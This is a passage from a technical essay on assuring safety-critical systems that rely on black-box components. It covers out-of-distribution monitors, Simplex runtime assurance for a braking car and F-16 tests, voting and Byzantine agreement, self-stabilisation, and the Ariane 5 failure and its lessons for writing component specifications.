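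Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. That standard is the more useful one where engineers have images with known true values, but they have no such images for an event that nobody has conceived. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs also has some value even when the output is right, because the supplier's tests provide no evidence about outputs in unfamiliar conditions.

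The European aviation regulator's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for the internal representation. The monitor rejects an image if the internal features that the network's estimate normally relies on are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. If the unit is sealed, the supplier would have to build this monitor.

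### Results on driving and landing data

Researchers often report a detector's false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the cases of interest. Lower rates are better, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an uninformative detector would score about 95%.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that uses statistics of an object detector's internal activity over four frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user. They tested it on laser-scanner recordings from nuScenes, and counted a miss if an object up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side had no matching detection within 3 m. The detector missed at least one such object in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15%).

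| Error frames caught | False alarms on good frames | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column follows from the other two and the error rate. Since 15% of all frames contain an error, an alarm at the 95% setting raises the probability of an error by only three percentage points, to 18%. Using several frames reduced false alarms, which the equivalent single-frame monitor raised on 82% of error-free frames. The detector's own confidence predicted errors worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high scores. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not claim that it can assure safety by itself.

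Dario and colleagues tested their rule-based monitor and their image-statistics monitor together with one that compares the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic runway images. All figures below are percentages of the full set of images, and the last column gives the network errors that rejecting the same number of images at random would catch.

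| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Wrong images caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude rules | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors removed nearly half of the errors, but they did so by rejecting 41% of the images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the internal-activity monitor clearly beat random rejection, and it needs access to the network.

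The image-statistics monitor rejected outputs more often on degraded images, but it rejected correct outputs as well as incorrect ones. In the densest artificial fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unusual movements in the recorded paths, speeds and headings of tracked road users. The method learns what is normal from 18,253 tracked objects in nuScenes and needs no labelled anomalies. Fertig and colleagues tested it on artificial anomalies because they knew of no public driving dataset with labelled ones. The method only flags objects for later analysis, so a false alarm takes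 up some of an engineer's time but doesn't make the car brake. Flagging objects for later analysis may therefore be the most practical use for monitors that raise many false alarms.

### What theory rules out

Better engineering may improve these figures, but no method can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues consider software that learns only from familiar examples. They call detection learnable if, with enough examples, the software's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of rules allows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given collection. Their results depend on what that collection contains:

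- If it contains every possible combination, detection is not learnable for any class of rules that can separate familiar from unfamiliar at all. Some inputs could then come from either source.
- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions. The class of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), every input is one that some rule would reject, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept.
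- If they never overlap and the rules come from a fully connected network or from common scores with a threshold, detection is learnable with a large enough network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.

Suppose the training images contain no snow. The specified conditions may include snow that the supplier happened not to record, or the system may never have been meant to drive in snow. The training images are the same in both cases, but a snowy image is outside the specified conditions only in the second, so no algorithm can classify it correctly in both cases from the training images alone.

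A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so the last result offers some hope in principle. But there are far too many to record, and the theorem does not give the number the supplier would have to collect. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar limits on how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

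Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, but prove that a minimum distance between them is. Detection is also learnable without that distance if the inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either group varies smoothly. Engineers may be unable to set an upper limit in advance on the number of examples needed, unless the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size. Real data may well have such properties, which would explain why detectors do better in practice than the general theorems suggest. For an unknown unknown, however, nobody can check the minimum distance beforehand, because it is an assumption about an event that no one has imagined.

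### Differences that a representation loses

The distance between images also depends on how software represents them. Many detectors first convert an image into a shorter list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculate the score from that. If a sofa on the road and an empty road have the same representation, they receive the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Thomas Dietterich argues that novelty detection therefore works only if the representation distinguishes unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and that no one can guarantee that it will.

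Ordinary training can make the problem worse. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network that learns to tell known classes apart also learns to suppress information that would separate known objects from unknown ones. Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis" holds that detectors built on such networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a detector could miss a sofa next to an ordinary car because the car supplies plenty of familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that such detectors will consistently miss truly new features that their representation captures poorly.

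### When the written conditions are wrong

A system can be outside its operating conditions, or it can be working from a wrong description of them. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that distinguish these two cases. They observe that out-of-distribution detection and run-time monitoring were not designed to recognise a wrong description.

At dusk, the braking car is outside its operating conditions, and a light sensor can detect this. In low sun, the obstacle detector fails even though its specification says it works in daylight. A monitor built from that specification checks for daylight, so it raises no alarm. A better light sensor would not help, because the reading is already correct. An out-of-distribution detector may also miss the problem if the training data included images with a low sun, because the glare resembles those images even though the network cannot find obstacles in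 it.

Evidence that a description is wrong has to come from a source that does not depend on it. Suppose the supplier states that at most 1% of daylight approaches contain more than five missed frames in a row. The integrator records obstacles independently with a radar and logs 300 daylight approaches, so there should be about three such failures at most. If the log contains 12, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with independent approaches and a true rate of 1%, fewer than one log in 10,000 would contain that many. The integrator then knows that the specification or the detector is wrong, but only after 12 failures, and still has to find out that the sun was the cause.

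### Signals for known and unknown unknowns

When a specification names an uncertainty, making it a known unknown, a monitor can detect the condition and signal the rest of the system. For example, no one can predict when a particular car will still be on the road at nightfall, but its light sensor can detect that it is getting dark. The system also needs a suitable sensor for each condition the specification names. If the specification mentions ice but the car has no sensor for the road ahead, the car will get no warning of ice.

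A monitor can catch an unknown unknown only if it disturbs something the system already measures, because no rule in the monitor refers to it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the predicted paths of road users with the paths they then take. It raises an alarm when the prediction errors change, and its designers have to balance detection delay against false alarms. Even without a rule about tow trucks, such a monitor might have raised an alarm before the collision in Phoenix, because the pickup moved in a different direction from the one Waymo's software predicted.

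Similarly, the quadcopter's landing estimates became unreliable with a longer camera buffer, and a check on the age of each image could have caught the problem even if nobody had thought of the buffer. But if a car's camera network represents a sofa as empty road and the radar detects no echo from it, every reading stays normal and no monitor raises an alarm before the car hits the sofa.

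## Guarantees that hold whatever a component does

Some designs stay safe even when a component's output is wrong and no monitor raises an alarm.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program and also have a fast one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time and its list is in order, which takes only one pass to check, the system uses that list. Otherwise the slow program sorts the items. The result is always correct, even if a person moving items by hand replaces the fast program.

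### A switch and a simple fallback

Control commands are harder to check than lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor lets a command through only if the safe controller could then take over and keep the system safe. Engineers originally wanted Simplex so they could test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running.

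The fallback can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it affects the vehicle only while the safety check allows it to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

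### One step of the braking car

Suppose an untrusted neural network operates the braking car's accelerator and brakes. Every 0.1 s, a switch either passes on the network's next command or falls back to full braking. For simplicity, the brakes act at once.

The worst command is full acceleration, which adds 3 m/s to this car's speed every second. A car that starts at 20 m/s and accelerates for 0.1 s reaches 20.3 m/s and travels

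20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m.

To stop from that speed it then needs

20.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25.76 m.

The total is 27.77 m. The switch must therefore hand over to the fallback when a trusted distance reading falls below about 27.8 m.

The invariant is that the obstacle is always at least *v*²/16 metres away, which is the distance the car needs to stop under full braking from its current speed *v*. If the switch accepts a command, the invariant will still hold 0.1 s later, even after the worst command. If it rejects the command, the car brakes and has enough distance left to stop.

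Because the threshold depends on speed, the proof no longer has to assume that the car drives at 20 m/s or less, and the guarantee still holds if the controller exceeds that speed. At 25 m/s, the threshold is 42.5 m. A delay in the brakes also raises the threshold. If they take 0.4 s to act and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the threshold at 20 m/s is 35.9 m.

The network may now output anything, for any reason, including one nobody has imagined. The engineers must instead trust the distance reading, the brakes and the model of the vehicle, which assumes that the car never speeds up by more than 3 m/s per second and can always slow down by 8. Ice makes the model wrong. If the distance reading comes from the same black-box detector, the car will still hit any obstacle that the detector misses. A radar accurate to within 1 m would raise the threshold only to 28.8 m, but it would still have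 to detect the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, with learned and safety-focused parts that cooperate.

Sha also requires that software faults in the untrusted part cannot corrupt the switch or the fallback, and that both run on time. Engineers have to verify the switch and the fallback, but AI is making that easier. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

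The guarantee also covers only the requirement that engineers gave the switch, so a car can avoid every obstacle and still drive to the wrong place. In the driving simulations of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), protecting the vehicle was not enough to keep its mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty.

### Checking every backup plan

A verified fallback is easy to find for a car that only has to stop, but much harder to find for a group of fast aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify it. Their system always stores a backup plan, a sequence of commands that keeps it safe indefinitely if it goes on repeating the last one. For a car, the plan could be to pull over, stop and stay there. Each step works like this:

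1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. A decision module predicts what the plan would do. If the plan is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the system keeps the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the system keeps it and repeats it.

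The proof of safety is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still safe from the new position. No step of the proof relies on either controller being right. If a controller crashes or takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the system would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller stays in full control if its commands always leave a safe course of action available, the fallback controller always finds one, and the decision module always recognises it as safe.

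The tests used simulated robots that had to cross a circle without coming closer than 1.7 units to each other. The optimisation program that both controllers use was cut short to produce unsafe plans. With seven robots, the fallback controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

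In the other study, simulated F-16 fighter jets all flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest distance without the decision module | Closest distance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
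| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone were safe with four jets but sent them on needlessly wide detours. When there were 15 jets, they flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot means little for real aircraft, because the decision module predicted each flight with the same model that simulated the aircraft. Its predictions did not have to account for gusts or sensor errors. To account for them, the module would have to check every state they could produce. This check took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots, but the equations that describe the robots' motion are far simpler than those for the jets.

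Simulation speed is another limit. The laptop simulated one jet about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 jets, one after another, would take about 16 s. The system makes a new decision every 2 s. The jets would stay safe during the check by following the stored plan, but they would not be carrying out their mission.

### Tests in flight

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when AI began to fly the aircraft, including in a dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023.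 The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Keeping the risk this low depends on a safety pilot who is ready to take over, unlike the operator in Tempe.

An abrupt handover can ruin a manoeuvre that was still safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that blends the pilot's commands with those for a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The software continually predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began the backup manoeuvre now. For the braking car, the equivalent margin is *d* − *v*²/16, the distance that would remain after a full stop. Far from any limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the backup commands get more weight, until they replace the pilot's entirely.

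Singletary and colleagues tested this on the VISTA in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly. Every limit held, even when the pilot tried to break it. The untrusted component was a human, not a neural network. The method uses only the commands, so it treats a pilot and a network alike, but 14 scenarios cannot cover every sequence of commands that a network might produce. For the other sequences, engineers have to rely on the proof and the model of the aircraft.

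In 2026 the Air Force also used the X-62A to test safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. One of these missions took place on 29 April, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

### Outvoting a faulty unit

The switch in the braking car still needs a reliable distance reading. One way to get it is to install three sensors and use the middle reading. Suppose a radar, a laser scanner and the black-box detector are each accurate to within 3 m when they work. If one of them fails, whatever distance it reports, the middle reading still equals one of the two good readings or lies between them, so it is also within 3 m of the true distance. The switch would then have to act at 30.8 m.

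In general, a majority of 2*f* + 1 units gives the right answer even if *f* of them fail in arbitrary ways. This guarantee needs no description of the failures, but it does limit how many units may fail at once. Suppose each of three units fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two units fail together is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. Now suppose that some of each unit's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. If *p* is the failure rate of one unit and *β* the shared fraction of its failures, the vote fails with a probability of about

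*βp* + 3((1 − *β*)*p*)².

| Share of failures common to all three units | Failures of the vote per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the vote still fails on about 1 demand in 10,000, which is only ten times better than a single unit. Adding two more units would barely help, because the shared failures would affect all five.

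Burgio and colleagues list redundancy and voting among a car's processors as an open challenge, and suggest formally verifying that the voting works as intended. Such a proof would not show that the processors fail independently.

### Whether separate units fail separately

N-version programming, or voting among separately written versions of a program, relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

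Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0° as well as 180°. Programs from the two universities shared failures too, so a common teacher cannot explain the result.

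Critics objected that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had used a method much like the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

Voting reduced failures in their experiment, and they had never concluded that it was useless. A single program failed in 0.07% of tests on average, while a vote among three failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the published failure counts, the vote would have failed in only about 0.0001% of tests if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

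AI coding agents can now write many versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Over half of these programs never failed in the next million tests, but at least two failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, a smaller improvement than with the students' programs.

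The failures came mainly from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. A buyer could therefore still get the same fault from three suppliers, even if they were in different countries and used different tools.

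Neural networks share errors too. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted the missed and false detections common to all of them, which voting cannot correct.

| Number of different detectors | Errors common to all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
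| 5 | 4.4% |

If three detectors each erred independently in 19.4% of cases, they would all be wrong together in only 0.7%. The design of the networks affected how many errors they shared. Two detectors from the YOLO family had 14.5% of errors in common, while the best pair of unrelated designs had 7.1%.

A vote could discard a detector's correct answer. On a standard score from 0 to 1, three detectors voting together reached 0.560, while the best of the three alone reached 0.588. Votes among four detectors reached 0.609, and among five, 0.559. All the images came from one simulated town, so the exact figures may not carry over to real roads, but the pattern fits what Knight and Leveson found.

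Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that combining them works reasonably well when a low sun blinds the camera and the radar keeps measuring. The paper adds that this protection can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn sensor.

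### Agreement without a trusted voter

A single voter can also fail. If several computers each count the votes, a faulty unit may send them different values. This can happen by accident, since one receiver can read a weak electrical signal as 1 while another reads it as 0. If one computer controls the brakes on the left side of a car and another controls those on the right, they must make the same decision or the car may spin.

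*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that guaranteeing agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 units if up to *f* of them may behave in any way. The paper compares the units to generals who must decide together whether to attack, although some may be traitors. Agreement means that all working units make the same decision, and that they follow the sender's order if the sender is working.

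Three units are too few even for one fault. Suppose unit A sends an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. C has received "go on" from A, but B reports that A said "brake". There are two possible explanations:

- A is faulty and sent different orders.
- B is faulty and has misreported A's order.

C cannot tell these cases apart. It must follow A if B is faulty, so it goes on in both cases. For the same reason, B follows A's order to brake. If A is faulty, B and C then do opposite things, although both are working.

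A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each forward the order they received from A to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three orders it then has. If A is faulty, the other three all end up with the same three orders and so with the same majority. If D is faulty, B and C each have two correct copies of A's order against at most one false copy. Tolerating two faults takes seven units, and the method needs *f* + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate *f* faults. It assumes that every message arrives within a known time and that the receiver can identify the sender. If messages carry signatures that other units cannot forge, fewer units are enough.

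If four units run the same neural network and it misses a sofa on the road, all four will report that the road is empty. Under the theorem, this counts as four faults, not one. Similarly, the identical backup unit on Ariane 5 gave no protection because both units failed for the same reason.

### Recovery from any state

Voting cannot hide a failure that affects too many units at once, such as a power surge that scrambles the memory of every computer in a vehicle. Edsger Dijkstra showed in 1974, in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, that a system can still recover by itself. A self-stabilising system returns to correct operation from any state and stays there until the next fault.

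One of Dijkstra's examples is a ring of machines that must take turns, so that exactly one may act at any time. Each machine stores a number and can read its left neighbour's. With three machines and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the rules are:

- Machine 1 may act if its number equals that of machine 3, its left neighbour in the ring. It then adds 1 to its number, going back to 0 after 2.
- Machines 2 and 3 may act if their number differs from their left neighbour's. They then copy that number.

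Suppose a fault leaves the numbers 0, 2, 1. Machines 2 and 3 may both act, which is an error. If machine 2 acts first, the numbers become 0, 0, 1 and only machine 3 may act. It copies the 0, which gives 0, 0, 0, and then only machine 1 may act. From there the turn passes round the ring for ever. If machine 3 acts first instead, the numbers become 0, 2, 2 and again only one machine may act, so in both cases the ring recovers without any machine having to detect the error.

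The braking car could use the same principle in the software that smooths its distance readings. In each frame, the software subtracts the distance driven since the last frame from its previous estimate, then moves the result halfway towards the new reading. If a fault makes the stored estimate 64 m too long, the error falls to 32 m, then 16 m, and reaches 0.5 m after seven frames. A program that stored "the obstacle is behind us" and never checked again would not recover if a fault made that record wrong.

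The car travels 14 m without any guarantee during those seven frames, and a collision in that time cannot be undone. Self-stabilisation therefore suits communication networks and clocks better than emergency braking. It also requires faults to pause for long enough, and it repairs only a system's stored values, so the program must be intact. A k-resilient controller also needs such pauses but keeps its guarantees throughout.

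### What replaces trust in the component

| Method | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system stays within its safety limits under any command | A safe starting state; correct readings, vehicle model, switch and fallback |
| Black-Box Simplex | The same, even if the fallback controller is wrong | A safe first plan; correct readings, vehicle model and decision module |
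| Majority of 2*f* + 1 units | The output is correct | At most *f* units fail at once; the voter works |
| Agreement among 3*f* + 1 units | All working units make the same decision | At most *f* units are faulty; messages arrive in time from known senders |
| Self-stabilisation | The system returns to correct operation from any state | Faults pause for long enough; the programs are intact |

An unknown unknown inside the component can break these guarantees only if it also breaks an assumption in the last column. With Simplex, the braking car's safety depends mostly on things engineers can measure on a test track, such as the brakes and the delay. The distance reading is the exception, because it must be right for every obstacle the car might meet, including those nobody thought to put on the track.

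## What a component's specification must state

The braking car's engineers can measure its brakes and delays themselves, but they depend on what the supplier has written down about the detector. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a supplier and an integrator left a limit out of a specification.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the command to start its main engine. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. The failure happened in these steps:

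1. A program that aligned the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It served no purpose by then. Ariane 4 had needed the extra time so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold, and the developers kept the feature for the sake of commonality.
2. The program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, known as the horizontal bias. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
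3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value was too large to convert. The unit's specification required it to shut down its processor after any such error, and it did.
4. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

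The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they judged these values to be physically limited or to have a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The overflow was therefore a known unknown to the people who had analysed it, but there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption.

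The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A full black-box test would have required a real flight, but Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault. The inquiry wanted every mission-critical device to have a "declaration of limitation" stating the restrictions on use that follow from how it was built.

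### Whether a contract would have saved the rocket

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, call the loss a "reuse specification error". They argue that any reusable software should state its limits in the code, as a precondition on its inputs. With such a precondition, they say, a competent quality team would have checked every use of the conversion against it and found the conflict. They conclude that a language and method built on contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash.

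Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that this would have required the programmers to write a correct precondition for an event they considered improbable. Reviewers who understood both the unit and the rocket would then have had to examine it, and they would have needed the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out.

Jézéquel and Meyer's sample precondition contains mistakes. Garlington notes that it applies to an integer, although the failed conversion started from a floating-point number. Garlington also notes that it sets no lower limit, although a large negative value would overflow too. Their article also describes the 16-bit number as unsigned, which would make the limit 65,535 instead of 32,767.

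Garlington thinks an integrated test would have caught the fault without any contract. The project ran many simulations of complete flights, but with software models in place of the real units. Jézéquel later replied that the paper was "much less ambitious" than Garlington had thought.

Garlington is right that a precondition alone would not have been enough. Finding the conflict required both the unit's limit and the rocket's trajectory, expressed in the same quantities. Leaving the check on in flight would not have helped either, because a violated precondition raises an error, and the unit responded to errors by shutting down. This is a reason to put the limit where the integrator will read it, and to make the integrator state the intended use in the same terms. The inquiry recommended both, asking the project to make all restrictions on use explicit and to include trajectory data in specifications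 and test requirements.

### The statements and the reasons for them

The Ariane failure directly shows why a black-box component's specification must include some statements, and integrators need others for a proof or a failure estimate.

- **Operating conditions, in measurable terms.** People can disagree about whether dusk is still "daylight", but not about a reading in lux. A monitor can check only what something in the system can measure.
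- **The output and its largest error.** The proof for the braking car rests on the 3 m bound. The statement must also include the units and the point from which the component measures.
- **The kinds of failure, and whether the component signals each one.** A system can react to a signal, but it needs another source of information to discover a silent failure. The signal must also be impossible to confuse with ordinary data, as Ariane's diagnostic data were not.
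- **How often failures occur, and whether they occur together.** A failure rate per frame does not determine the rate per encounter, and a backup with the same software will share the same faults.
- **Timing.** At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 s old is already 2 m out of date.
- **Behaviour outside the operating conditions.** If the specification says nothing, the component may do anything. The Ariane inquiry recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate.
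- **The evidence for each figure, and the confidence it supports.** A bound of 3 m could come from a proof, a thousand test drives or a guess.
- **The version.** A change to the software or its settings can invalidate every figure, as a longer camera buffer did for the quadcopter's landing estimates.
- **What the supplier left open on purpose.** Without this, integrators cannot distinguish a choice from an oversight. They may also come to rely on something that the present version happens to do and the next one will not.

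### The braking car's detector

The supplier's original promise, an error of at most 3 m in daylight and within 80 m, covers only the first two items, and not fully. A more complete specification might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | At least 1,000 lux; visibility of at least 200 m; car speed of at most 20 m/s; sun at least 20° above the horizon or more than 40° to the side of the camera's direction |
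| Obstacles covered | Any solid object at least 30 cm high and 30 cm wide, in the car's path and at most 80 m away |
| Output | Distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest obstacle, or "clear", or "fault"; error of at most 3 m except in the failures below |
| Silent failures | Missed obstacle; error above 3 m; false obstacle |
| Signalled failures | Blocked lens, overheating or internal fault, all reported as "fault" in the next frame |
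| Rate and dependence | More than five bad frames in a row in at most 1.6% of approaches; at most one false obstacle within 48 m per 1,000 hours; units with the same software are likely to fail together |
| Timing | Ten outputs a second, each at most 0.2 s after its image and stamped with the time of that image |
| Outside the conditions | Continues to report its best estimate; marks it "unassured" in poor light, but does not recognise a low sun |
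| Evidence | 999 approaches, nine of them with more than five bad frames in a row; 3,000 hours of clear road without a false obstacle; 95% confidence in both rates |
| Version | Software 4.2, with a camera buffer of one image |
| Left open on purpose | Smaller or more distant objects; what kind of object it is; how fast it moves |

The original data sheet did not mention low sun, which is now a known unknown for the integrator too. The car can check this condition without a glare sensor by calculating the sun's position from the date, the time and its location and heading. The rule is cautious, since it also excludes cloudy evenings without glare.

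A specification that gives 1.6% as an upper bound must also state the confidence level. Nine of the 999 test approaches (0.9%) contained a long run of bad frames, but a detector with a true rate of 1.6% would do that well or better about one time in twenty. Conformal prediction applied to the same recordings gives a 99% chance, averaged over possible sets of recordings, that the next approach will contain no such run. Both figures are correct, but an integrator who reads "99%" without an explanation cannot tell whether it is the confidence level for a bound on the rate or the average chance that the next approach will contain no such run.

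The integrator can also use the specification to work out what else the car needs. The braking proof allowed 0.4 s between a frame arriving and the brakes acting, so a detector that uses 0.2 s leaves 0.2 s for everything else. With the 48 m threshold, and if the proof's other assumptions hold, the car stops in time in at least 98.4% of approaches. It could still collide in up to about one approach in 60, so it needs another way to find obstacles. The specification's line on dependence rules out using a second copy of the same detector for this.

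### Events that nobody listed

A specification cannot list unknown unknowns, but it can state how to treat every case it does not mention. By default, the detector's specification covers any solid object that is large enough, such as a sofa. A supplier that tested only with vehicles and pedestrians should not make such a broad promise.

For weather, light and road surfaces, it is safer for the specification to treat every condition it does not list as outside the operating conditions. An integrator then cannot assume that the detector works in a dust storm if dust storms are not listed. This default also needs a test that the car can carry out, because otherwise the car cannot react when the dust arrives and the default protects only the supplier. For example, the car could mark an output "unassured" when the image's brightness or contrast is outside the range recorded in testing, although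 such tests miss many unfamiliar events and raise many false alarms.

A specification can also describe how the supplier searched for problems, including where and when it recorded its data, which factors it varied, and who reviewed the results. An integrator in Norway would want to know if all 999 approaches were in southern Spain. The supplier can add an estimate of what the search missed, such as the 0.06% chance that the next obstacle is of a kind neither listed nor logged. The Ariane inquiry recommended a similar search of the flight software, in which engineers would identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, and people from outside the project would take part in the reviews.

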